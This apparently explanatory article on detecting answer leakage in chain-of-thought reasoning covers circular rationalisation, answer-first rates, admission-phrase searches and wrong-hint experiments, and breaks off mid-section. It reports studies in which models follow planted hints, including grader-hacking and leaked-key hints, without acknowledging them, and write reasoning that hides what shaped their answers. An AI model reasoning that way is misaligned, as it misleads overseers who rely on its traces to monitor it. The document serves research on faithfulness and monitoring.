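# Detecting answer leakage in chain-of-thought reasoning

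## What answer leakage is and where it comes from

In research on language models, answer leakage occurs when information from a known answer enters reasoning that is supposed to work that answer out. It arises because people often give a model the correct answer and ask it for the steps, whether to make training data, run tutoring software, or test how the model responds to a hint. The steps may derive the answer or only justify it, and readers often cannot tell which from a quick reading.

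A small problem makes the difference concrete. A school buys 7 boxes of 24 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of 30 pupils. How many pencils remain? The answer is 18, and a derived solution runs like this:

> Seven boxes of 24 hold 168 pencils. Thirty pupils with 5 each take 150. Since 168 − 150 = 18, there are 18 pencils left.

A circular solution reaches the same place:

> Giving 30 pupils 5 pencils each takes 150 pencils. With 18 remaining, the boxes must have held 150 + 18 = 168. Since 168 − 150 = 18, there are 18 pencils left.

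Every number in the circular version is correct, but it gets 168 by adding the answer to 150 instead of multiplying 7 by 24. It then subtracts the 150, which gives back the answer it started with. If the supplied answer had been 20, the same steps would have produced 20. This is a rationalisation, which is reasoning composed to justify an answer already fixed. The derived version is a derivation because its steps lead from the question to the answer without using the answer as a premise.

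### Why a correct answer does not settle the matter

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before or alongside its final answer, and a trace is one instance of it. The reference answer, which many papers call the gold answer or the answer key, is the answer supplied from outside. In training, a teacher model writes traces for a large set of problems, and a student model learns to reproduce them. Since nobody can read all the traces, developers apply a correctness filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer matches the reference answer. According to *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the standard recipe is to sample traces, keep the correct ones, and fine-tune (that is, train further) on those. Both pencil solutions pass the filter because it compares only the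 final number with the reference answer and doesn't check the steps before it.

A model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning even when no reference answer has leaked. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models mark defects in one model's solutions to AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. Solutions with a correct final answer had 0.99 defects on average, 0.17 of them fatal. Solutions with a wrong answer averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. Fatal defects were therefore about fourteen times rarer when the answer was correct, which makes a correct answer evidence of sound reasoning but not a guarantee that any particular trace is sound.

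Many of the errors that go undetected are harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 physics traces that contained a reasoning error but reached the correct answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra too small to change the result. Only two traces had no valid argument for their answer. One of these concerned a model of a violin with a mute on its bridge, and its answer was right because the added mass also lowers the parameter in question. Because all 24 final answers were correct, giving a monitor the reference answer would not have helped it find the errors.

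A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the model could have reached it without reasoning. A model that hasn't seen the reference answer has to reach 18 on its own, and most faulty reasoning leads to a different answer. If 18 is in the prompt, the model can copy it, and the filter then checks only that it copied correctly. Multiple-choice questions also weaken the evidence, because the model can guess. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that guessing among five options succeeds about 20% of the time, and that crude heuristics such as word similarity raise this to around 30%. It also describes a recurring pattern among correctly answered questions: the answer must have a certain property, this option has the property, therefore this option is the answer. A correctness filter passes these traces even though they never explain why the option has the property.

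### Where models meet the answer

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) is an early method that much later work refers to. Zelikman and colleagues wanted a model to improve by training on its own reasoning. In each round, the model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, attempted every problem, and the researchers kept the traces that ended in correct answers. This left the model with nothing to learn from on the problems it failed, so they added a step they called rationalisation. They put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for a trace in the usual style. For example, in a question about where grapes go just before checking out, they wrote "(CORRECT)" beside the option "grocery cart". If the new trace ended correctly, they deleted the hint from the prompt and added the trace to the training set as though the model had produced it unaided. They then fine-tuned the original model on all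 the traces they had collected and began another round.

Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. In 2022, researchers used the term for a method of tackling hard problems, and they later came to use it mainly for a defect.

The practice has since grown from a fallback for failed problems into a way of producing whole datasets. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines reverse chain-of-thought generation as writing a coherent derivation from a given question to a given answer. It is appealing because verified question-answer pairs are plentiful but written-out derivations are scarce. Cost matters too, and the literature's notation for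 these methods shows why.

Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the reference answer and $R$ the trace. A model working answer-blind draws its trace from the distribution $P(R \mid Q)$. A model with the reference answer in its prompt draws from $P(R \mid Q, A)$. Forward generation samples from $P(R \mid Q)$ and discards the failures, as Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CoTranslator*, set out. If $F(R)$ is the final answer of a trace, the traces that remain follow the distribution

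$$P_{\text{kept}}(R \mid Q, A) = \frac{P(R \mid Q)\,\mathbf{1}[F(R) = A]}{Z},$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a correct trace and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the probability that an answer-blind attempt succeeds. On average the teacher needs $1/Z$ attempts for each trace it keeps. A problem it solves one time in sixteen therefore costs sixteen attempts, and one it never solves yields nothing. Reverse generation needs a single call.

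In this literature, $P(R \mid Q, A)$ means the distribution of traces a model writes when the answer is in its prompt. This differs from conditioning on the answer in probability theory, which would give exactly $P_{\text{kept}}$, the successful answer-blind traces in their original proportions. A model prompted with the answer writes whatever text is likely to follow that prompt, which can include traces it would almost never write from the question alone, such as the circular pencil solution. Peng and colleagues call the result a mismatch between training and use, because the student learns from traces drawn from $P(R \mid Q, A)$ and must later reason under $P(R \mid Q)$. Such training can reduce the student's accuracy considerably (discussed in a later section).

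Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested whether seeing the correct answer improves a model's reasoning. They gave the answer to four small or mid-sized commercial and open models, then measured how well the models found faulty steps in a solution and how good their own traces were. Fault-finding showed no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and a negligible gain in the other. Trace quality improved for all four models on one of four datasets, but not consistently on the other three. The reasons to use reverse generation are therefore volume and price, rather than better reasoning.

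In tutoring software, by contrast, the model has the answer because a teacher has uploaded the key. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose instructions included the correct answer as a private note and told it to write its explanation "as if deriving the answer from the problem". In this field, "answer leakage" can also mean that a tutor gives the solution away to the pupil, which is what most evaluations test for. The concern here is whether the private key has shaped an explanation that is supposed to be independent of it.

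In a newer family of training methods, the teacher has the answer but writes no trace. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question, say the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and writes an attempt. The teacher receives the question and a worked solution ending in 14, with a request to solve the problem in its own way. At each position of the student's attempt, the teacher then assigns probabilities to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The worked solution is "privileged information", available during training but not in use. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) count more than two hundred works in this line and warn that a teacher with too much information can bias the student towards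 shortcuts that the student cannot take without the solution. Leakage in these methods passes through the teacher's probabilities, so there is no answer-visible trace to inspect.

Researchers also plant answers on purpose. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes three such hints: an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor, a label in the prompt's metadata, and black squares beside one of the options. These hints usually point to a wrong answer, so a change in the model's choice shows their effect. A later section covers the results. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this research, including an evaluation that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint.

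### Five questions that are easy to confuse

People can mean several different things when they say that a trace "leaks" or "rationalises", and evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

A trace's provenance is whether the answer was visible to the model, which can be checked in a log of the prompt. Provenance doesn't show what the model did with the answer. Lee and colleagues kept the reference answer in the prompt and varied only the request. They found that nearly all the damage to student models came from asking for reasoning that arrives at the answer, rather than from the answer's presence. For this reason, "answer-visible" describes any prompt that contains the reference answer, while "answer-conditioned" describes only those that also ask the model to reach it.

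A phrase in the trace such as "the key gives 18" is strong evidence of where the answer came from, but it can be innocent. Zaman and Srivastava note that a model may mention a hint only when checking its result at the end, after reasoning that the hint did not influence. Tang and colleagues therefore score three things separately: whether the trace mentions an expected answer, whether the model uses that answer to skip required reasoning, and whether the trace contains a complete derivation that does not depend on it.

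Whether seeing the reference answer changed what a model wrote is a causal question, so it requires a comparison with what the same model writes when that answer is absent or different. Shen and colleagues separate this influence from the evidence of the answer in the text itself. In one of their problems, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen for each hour outside, four hours a day for eight days, and needs four 8-ounce bottles. The researchers took an explanation written with the answer in view, cut it off at several points, and had the model answer immediately from each fragment, without the reference answer. The model failed at every cut and succeeded only on the full text, as it did with an explanation written without seeing the answer. The opening lines therefore contained no more evidence of the answer than they would have if the model had not seen it.

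**Is the trace self-contained?** A trace is self-contained if a reader with only the question can follow and check it to its conclusion. This depends only on the text, however it was produced, and a developer can train for it even when the model sees the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give a teacher model the question and the solution, and train it to "connect-the-dots". The teacher earns reward when its explanation makes the solution more probable to a student model. That reward alone would favour explanations that simply repeat the solution, so a penalty applies to steps that the student would find improbable given only the question and the text so far. Their students did better than students trained on traces from much larger models, which is evidence against any rule that seeing the answer spoils a trace.

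A reasoning trace is faithful if it matches the process that produced the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava take this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) and argue that failing to mention a hint does not prove a trace unfaithful. A written account compresses a large computation, so it may be incomplete without being false. *Lie to Me* adds the related idea of monitorability. A model's traces can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if they leave out factors that mattered.

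Some imagined traces for the pencil problem show how the answers can differ. The table specifies how the model reached 18, which a reader would not know from the trace alone.

| Trace | Visible? | Mentioned? | Changed the text? | Self-contained? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circular solution, written from the key | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| "The key gives 18, so the answer is 18" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
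| The derived solution, then "this agrees with the key" | Yes | Yes | Last line only | Yes | Yes |
| The circular solution, written around the model's own guess | No | No | No | No | No |

The circular solution is identical with and without an answer key in the prompt, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the prompt included one.

A trace written from the answer key can also be a complete proof. Suppose the task is to split 8,633 into prime factors and the prompt contains the answer, 89 × 97. The model writes that 89 × 97 = 8,633, that neither factor is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and that both are therefore prime, since any composite number below 121 has a prime factor smaller than 11. Anyone can check this proof from the question alone, and starting from the key doesn't weaken it. But the trace leaves out the search, in which a solver who tried the primes in order would fail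 23 times before reaching 89. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the factorisation is right, but the trace doesn't help a student model work out where to start on the next number. If the trace presents 89 as a lucky first try, the mathematics is still sound, but the trace is an unfaithful account of how the model got the answer. Telling a model to write "as if deriving" is roughly a request for such a trace.

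Models can rationalise an answer even when they are given no reference answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models two-option questions with no hint and read the models' internal activity at the last token before the reasoning began. A simple statistical probe could predict the final answer from that activity alone. On questions about anachronisms and social norms, it scored at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes the same phenomenon in an openly available model, whose reasoning is often locally sound and takes account of the premises, although the model commits to an answer before the reasoning and regardless of it. The effect depends on the task. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps generally helped accuracy most, Cox and colleagues' probe scored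 between 0.69 and 0.88, which suggests that the models did much of the reasoning needed to find the answer in the trace itself.

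## Signs in the text: where and how the answer appears

The least compute-intensive tests for answer leakage use only the finished trace. A program can search it for the reference answer, record how early that answer first appears, or look for phrases such as "according to the hint". These searches need very little compute, even for millions of traces. They can show that one batch of traces differs from another, but they provide much weaker evidence about any single trace.

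### Finding the answer string

An exact search works best when the answer is one distinctive number. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched AIME traces for the correct integer standing alone, so a search for 18 would not match 180. For multiple-choice questions and logic-grid puzzles, they used a language model to find the answer because exact matching was unreliable. The answer to a logic grid has many parts, and most of them can appear in a trace well before the complete answer does.

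Even when the answer is a single number, many matches in the trace are not evidence of leakage. Suppose a bus carries 40 people, 15 get off and 15 get on, and the question is how many are now aboard. The answer is 40, so a trace that begins by restating the question contains the answer in its first line. An intermediate value can also equal the answer. If 2x = 8 and the question asks for x² − 3x, then x is 4 and so is the answer. A model may also try the correct value, reject it and come back to it later, or list all five options of a multiple-choice question before considering any of them. A match in the last lines is weak evidence too, since every complete solution ends by stating its result, and many then repeat it in a check.

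The search also misses answers. A trace may contain 1/2 where the key has 0.5, or "eighteen" where it has 18. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how often this kind of search goes wrong in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. Their rules for competition mathematics looked for the correct answer inside a box, after "therefore", or after phrases such as "the answer should be", with a looser rule for other cases. They checked the rules against 100 sentences they had labelled by hand. Of the sentences the rules flagged, 92% did commit to the answer, but the rules flagged only 74% of the sentences that committed to it.

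A string search cannot find an answer that the model used without stating it. For example, a model factorising 8,633 might try 89 first because it has the answer key, but write "89 × 97" only in the last line. The search would find the match there, as it would if the model had found the factors without the key.

### The answer-first rate

Position adds information, because a model that has to work an answer out usually needs some text to do it. Lee and colleagues call a trace answer-first if it states the reference answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. For a trace $c$, let $\mathrm{pos}(c)$ be the point where the answer first appears, as a fraction of the length of the reasoning. The answer-first rate of a collection $C$ is then

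$$\mathrm{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{pos}(c) < 0.2],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for an answer-first trace and 0 otherwise. Take five traces in which the answer first appears at 0.02, 0.15, 0.20, 0.64 and 0.91. Two of these positions are below 0.2, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. The trace at exactly 0.20 does not count. If a sixth trace never states the answer, the rate falls to 33% if the researcher keeps that trace in the total and stays at 40% if not.

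Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, one answer-blind and one answer-conditioned. Every trace ended in the correct answer. The answer-first rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind traces and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The median first position moved from 0.587 to 0.297, and the share of traces with the answer in the first 5% rose from 13.3% to 41.9%. (The paper also gives 46.8% for the answer-conditioned rate. The 438 answer-first traces are 46.8% of all 935, and 47.4% of the 924 that state the answer in their reasoning.)

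These figures don't depend much on the details of the measurement. A stricter matching rule agreed with the original on 98.9% of the answer-conditioned traces, and moving the threshold to 10% or 30% changed the share of early answers only to 43.4% or 49.6%. The result is strong evidence that the prompt changed how this model writes. It also matters in practice, because stating the answer early accounted for much of the harm to student models (discussed in a later section).

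The shift did not appear in one of the eight models in the main comparison, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its answer-first rate was 0.2 points lower when it was given the answer, so the test detects nothing for that model. The rate also depends on the instruction. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the answer but told it to derive the result first and state the answer only at the end, the rate was 36.0%, roughly midway between its other two rates.

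Code needs a different sign, because the reference answer is a whole program. Lee and colleagues looked for verbatim fragments of the reference solution in 379 matched pairs of traces for short Python tasks. A fragment appeared in the first 20% of the reasoning in 1.3% of answer-blind traces and 13.0% of answer-conditioned ones. Across the whole trace, the shares were 12.2% and 92.1%. A trace is less likely to match part of a program by chance than to match a number, which probably explains why the contrast is much sharper than in mathematics.

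### What an early answer says about one trace

Over a quarter of the answer-blind mathematics traces were answer-first, so an early answer cannot convict a trace. How much it should raise suspicion depends on how common answer-conditioned traces are in the pool. If a share $\pi$ of the pool is answer-conditioned, and the sign appears in a fraction $a$ of those traces and a fraction $b$ of the answer-blind ones, Bayes' rule gives

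$$P(\text{conditioned} \mid \text{sign}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}.$$

If half the traces in a pool are answer-conditioned, a trace with the answer-first sign has a 0.474 / (0.474 + 0.266), or 64%, chance of being answer-conditioned, compared with 50% for a trace picked at random. If only a tenth of the pool is answer-conditioned, the chance falls to 0.0474 / (0.0474 + 0.2394), or about 17%, so about five out of six flagged traces are not answer-conditioned. The table applies the same calculation to the other signs that Lee and colleagues measured.

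| Sign | Answer-blind traces with it | Answer-conditioned traces with it | Chance of conditioning, half the pool | Chance of conditioning, a tenth of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in first 20% | 26.6% | 47.4% | 64% | 17% |
| Answer in first 5% | 13.3% | 41.9% | 76% | 26% |
| Answer in first 1,000 characters | 12.2% | 42.0% | 77% | 28% |
| Code fragment in first 20% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 91% | 53% |
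| Code fragment anywhere | 12.2% | 92.1% | 88% | 46% |

A late answer is even weaker evidence that a trace is clean than an early answer is that it is leaked. In the evenly mixed pool, 42% of the traces that are not answer-first are still answer-conditioned. A check for early answers would miss the circular solution to the pencil problem, because its first "18" comes about a third of the way through, after the sentence about the pupils.

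A threshold of 5% would have separated these two collections better than 20%. Nearly all the early answers in the answer-conditioned traces came in the first 5% of the trace. The answer first appeared between 5% and 20% in about 13% of the answer-blind traces but only 5% or 6% of the answer-conditioned ones, so a first appearance in that range is mild evidence that the model had not seen the key. A threshold chosen because it suits one dataset should still be tested on another.

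The problem itself accounts for many early answers. A model that can solve an easy problem at once may write down the answer and spend the rest of the trace checking it. Lee and colleagues found that when a problem's answer-conditioned trace was answer-first, its answer-blind trace was too in 48.9% of cases, compared with 6.0% for the remaining problems. These percentages imply that the answer came early in both traces for about 214 problems, only in the answer-conditioned trace for about 224, and only in the answer-blind trace for about 30. So when exactly one trace of a pair was answer-first, it was the answer-conditioned one roughly 88% of the time. Comparing a suspect trace with answer-blind attempts at the same problem is therefore much more informative than applying one threshold to every trace.

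The 26.6% rate cannot be assumed to hold for a new set of problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the same Qwen3-8B was answer-first in 38.7% of its traces with no answer in the prompt, measured against its own final answer. Roytburg and colleagues found the opposite tendency in about 50,000 correct traces from twelve models on competition mathematics. The median first statement of the answer came 86.6% of the way through the trace, and only 15.6% of traces stated it in the first half. The models, problems and matching rules all differed from those of Lee and colleagues, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. Researchers therefore need to measure a baseline with the same matcher, generator and problems as the traces they are checking.

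Relative position also depends on what comes after the answer. If a model reaches its result 5,000 characters into a 10,000-character trace, the position is 0.5. If the model adds another 20,000 characters of checking at the end, the position drops to 0.17 and the trace counts as answer-first, although the derivation has not changed. Such checking is common enough that *APR* (2026), a method for reducing redundant reasoning, uses the answer's first appearance to find where the redundancy begins.

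Trace length also matters in the other direction. Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned traces were shorter than the answer-blind ones, with a median of 18,200 characters against 24,700. An answer at character 4,000 has position 0.22 in an 18,200-character trace and 0.16 in a 24,700-character one, so only the longer trace counts as answer-first. Counting characters from the start avoids this problem, and on that measure the answer-conditioned trace stated the answer before its answer-blind counterpart on 75% of problems. But a fixed character window covers most of a short trace and very little of a long one, so reporting both measures is sensible.

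### Searching for an admission

A phrase that refers to a supplied answer is a more specific sign of leakage than the answer itself, since a model working from the question alone has little reason to write "the hint says". Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, counted occurrences of twelve such phrases, including "reference solution", "given answer" and "using the hint", ignoring capitalization. They gave Qwen3-8B the reference solutions to problems it had failed in all 64 of its own attempts. The resulting traces averaged 26.35 matches each, enough for a reader to see the leak without statistical analysis.

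Wu and colleagues treat any match as certain proof of leakage, which goes slightly too far. Their program matches the phrase regardless of context, so "none of the given answer choices fits" would count as an admission. Such a sentence would rarely appear in solutions to their competition problems, but it is likely on a multiple-choice test. *Lie to Me* checks for such errors by running its phrase patterns on traces written without any hint, where any match is a false positive.

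The absence of a match proves much less. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the model a hint about its earlier mistake, told it not to discuss the hint, and let it continue from a partial attempt. The continuations still averaged 25.44 matches. The researchers then repeated the procedure with the same hints but allowed only next tokens that the model would have given a probability above 2% without the hint. This rule excludes most openings of a phrase like "the hint says", and matches fell to 0.02 per trace. Yet the hint still influenced the choice among the permitted tokens, and the model solved 63 of 197 problems that it had failed in all 64 unaided attempts. Lexical anchoring, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that a later section explains, can also miss dependence on the answer. Peng and colleagues found that telling a model to conceal the answer lowers the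 overlap without removing the dependence.

How much a phrase list misses also depends on how the model words its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied 38 patterns to 10,276 traces in which a planted hint had moved the model to a wrong answer. The patterns found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them. When language-model judges read the traces with no match, the total rose to 82.6%. The judges raised the figure only from 97.5% to 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, but from 37.5% to 67.4% for Nemotron-Nano-9B. Ranking these two models by phrase matches alone would partly measure how closely their wording fits the list.

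Young's hints were all wrong, whereas the reference answers in training data are usually right, and this difference may matter more than the wording. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 with a developer's note stating that the correct answer was (A). They read the outputs by hand to learn how the model referred to the note, then searched for those phrases automatically. The model mentioned the note in 283 of 299 traces (94.6%) when the note was wrong, but in only 2 of 146 (1.4%) when it was right.

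The correct note still seems to have had an effect. The model rechecked its work or considered another arrangement in 62.3% of the puzzles whose answer was (A) when there was no note, and in 45.2% when there was. A lack of checks is weak evidence that the note influenced any single trace, since more than a third of the traces written without a note had none either. Across the collection, though, the drop indicates an influence that the phrase search almost entirely missed.

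The difference from the 26 matches per trace in Wu and colleagues' experiment is probably due to how much each model needed the answer, although the models and prompts also differed. DeepSeek-R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without help, so a correct note only confirmed what it had already worked out. Qwen3-8B could not solve its problems and had to rely on the solution it was given. A phrase search is therefore most likely to detect leakage on problems the model cannot solve, and most likely to miss it where the model could have written a plausible derivation without the answer.

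## Experiments that supply a wrong answer

DeepSeek-R1 could solve some puzzles without help, so its final answers to those puzzles could not show whether a correct note had mattered. A wrong reference answer removes that ambiguity. If a model answers 18 to the pencil problem on its own but 20 when the key gives 20, the key changed the output, whatever reasons appear in the trace. This method is called counterfactual prompting.

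### One question, three prompts

The full design puts the same question to the model under three prompts that are otherwise as alike as possible:

1. The prompt contains no reference answer.
2. The prompt contains the correct reference answer, 18.
3. The prompt contains a wrong reference answer, say 20.

The researcher compares the final answers and then the traces. The prompts with 18 and 20 differ only in that number, so a difference between their outputs comes from the number rather than from the presence of a key. The run without a key is the baseline.

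Some models would have given the planted answer by chance, so a fair count subtracts a baseline. For a planted answer $w$, the net effect is

$$\Delta_w = P(\text{answer} = w \mid \text{key} = w) - P(\text{answer} = w \mid \text{no key}).$$

If a model chooses the planted option on 30 of 100 questions when a hint names it, and on 8 without the hint, the hint accounts for at least 22 of the 30. A positive $\Delta_w$ larger than sampling noise would produce shows that the reference influenced the output. A change to some other wrong answer is much weaker evidence of this, because almost any edit to a prompt alters some outputs.

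Researchers also use this design on language-model graders. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), discussed in a later section, found that the graders' marks shift when the reference solution is false.

### The hint experiments

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach to chain-of-thought research in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as a positional pattern in the answers of the worked examples or an opinion attributed to an authority. These features shifted models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

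Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic built a larger test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. For cases where the hint had changed the answer, they measured how often the model acknowledged the hint in its trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning in settings where using a hint earned reward. Hint use rose, but the models acknowledged it less than 2% of the time.

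In *Lie to Me*, Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, the target. Young counted a case as influenced if the answer changed to the target. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace openly relied on the hint. The table gives the wording of Young's hints and the results.

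| Hint | What the model saw | Influenced cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A statement that it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer-key tag around the option's letter | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | A statement that the automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
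| Unethical information | An answer said to come from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The target option moved to position A | 186 | Not judged |

The five hints given in words changed the answer to the target in about a third of runs, which is solid evidence of influence. The acknowledgement rates are less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in Anthropic's test, and Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a looser standard of acknowledgement. The standard made a large difference for the professor hint. Young's phrase search and panel of judges found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases, while Sonnet found one in 53.9%. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues on other grounds can pass one test and fail the other. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hint and the grader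 as well as the model.

More recent models still follow planted answers. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, put a wrong answer in a metadata tag and tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without the tag. All eleven chose the planted option more often than at baseline. The researchers measured hidden influence as the rate at which a model followed the tag without acknowledging it, minus the baseline rate. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5.

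The test uses only questions the models can usually solve, which addresses the objection that a model with no idea of the answer is right to take a hint. Removing this restriction hardly changed how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the tag, so ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the effect, at least for that model.

### A wrong key in a tutor's instructions

Word problems are closer to generating training data than multiple-choice questions are, because the model has to write steps that end in the planted number, whereas on a multiple-choice test it can adopt a hint by changing one letter. Shen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems from GSM8K. The model explained each problem once with no answer key, once with the correct key, and once with a key that was one higher than the correct answer. They turned off random sampling, so the same prompt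 always produced the same text.

Accuracy was 78.2% with no key, 89.1% with the correct key and 61.3% with the wrong key. Of the 387 wrong responses under the wrong key, 272 ended in the injected value, which was one above the correct answer, 113 ended in another wrong number and two contained no readable answer. The paper does not report how many of the answers written without a key were already one too high. Only 218 of those answers were wrong, so even if all of them were one too high, the key would still account for at least 54 of the 272. Wrong answers to word problems are rarely exactly one too high, so the true figure is probably much closer to 272.

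The correct key had a large effect too. The model answered 746 problems correctly both without a key and with the correct key, so it answered 145 correctly only with the key and 36 only without it. The 145 make up two-thirds of the 218 problems it got wrong without a key. Copying a correct key cannot produce a wrong answer, so the 36 problems give a rough idea of how often changing the prompt leads this model to a wrong answer for other reasons. Those reasons may also explain some of the 113 wrong answers that did not match the wrong key.

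These results come from one small model, one dataset and one kind of wrong key. Within those limits, they show that a private key can control the conclusion of an explanation that the model was told to write as if it were working from the problem. (The next section covers what happened when the researchers replayed the explanations written from the correct key with that key removed.)

### When the model keeps its own answer

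A model that ignores a wrong answer may still depend on a correct one. For example, a model asked to factorise 8,633 might be given the wrong key 87 × 97. It can multiply, get 8,439, reject the key and search for the factors itself. If the key is instead 89 × 97, the same check succeeds and the model doesn't need to search. The experiment records no switch because the final answer is correct both times, even though the model took its factors entirely from the key when the key was correct.

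The evidence suggests this asymmetry is common. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash problems with free-form answers. Each hint was either attributed to a professor or labelled as restricted data. The table shows the models' accuracy on 100 AIME problems alongside the results of Shen and colleagues.

| Model, problems and source of the hint | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
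|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K, teacher's key | 78.2% | 89.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o, AIME, professor | 17.5% | 47.9% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, AIME, restricted data | 17.5% | 70.8% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, AIME, professor | 68.5% | 94.4% | 62.9% |

With the professor hint, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 30 points when the hint was correct and barely changed when it was wrong. Accuracy is a poor measure of whether the model switched to the wrong hint, because GPT-4o failed more than 80% of the problems unaided and could have replaced one wrong answer with another. A researcher who ran only the wrong-answer condition could therefore conclude mistakenly that the model ignores professors. The paper does not report the right measure, which is how often the final answer equals the planted value.

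The wrong values may also have been easy to reject. Marioriyad and colleagues made them by multiplying the correct answer by a random number between 0.1 and 10 and adding an integer between −100 and 100. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and this procedure can produce negative numbers, fractions and values in the thousands. (The Gemini figures need a separate caution. Only 35 of its 100 responses to the wrong professor hint followed the required format, against 73 with no hint, so the two percentages describe different sets of problems.)

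Gemini acknowledged the professor's answer in 26% of its valid responses when the answer was wrong and in none when it was correct. Cornish and Rogers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o acknowledged the correct answer in only 4% of responses, far too few to account for its 30-point gain.

A stronger test plants a wrong answer that the model is relatively likely to choose. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, did this with Qwen3.5-27B on four-option questions, using the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability. On questions the model almost never missed, a bare note naming that option produced an error rate of 10.9% when it was in the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 21.7% when it came just after the options. The model therefore usually kept its correct answer, but on questions it had first answered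 wrongly, a bare note with the correct answer led it to choose that answer 80% of the time.

Those two results come from different questions, which matters for answer leakage because developers most need reference answers for problems that the teacher model cannot solve. The model has little basis for rejecting the answer it is given to such a problem, so its resistance to wrong answers on easy problems is a poor guide to its behaviour on hard ones.

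A model that resists a bare wrong answer may also still follow a fuller reference. Errors rose to 67% when Ni followed the wrong note with a persuasive but false argument and put both before the question. Naming an authority as the source and removing a hedge such as "I am not sure" each added 10 to 27 points. If a model doesn't switch to the wrong answer, the result therefore applies only to the wording, position and wrong value tested. A convincing negative result would need several wordings, positions and wrong values, on problems that are difficult for the model.

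### Where the influence enters the reasoning

Suppose the answer key for the pencil problem gives 20 and the model answers 20. The model may have correctly computed 168 − 150 = 18 and then switched to the key's answer in the last line. It may have written that seven boxes of 24 hold 170 pencils, so that the subtraction gives 20. Or it may have written the circular solution with 20 in place of 18. Comparing final answers gives all three the same score, although the error is in a different place in each.

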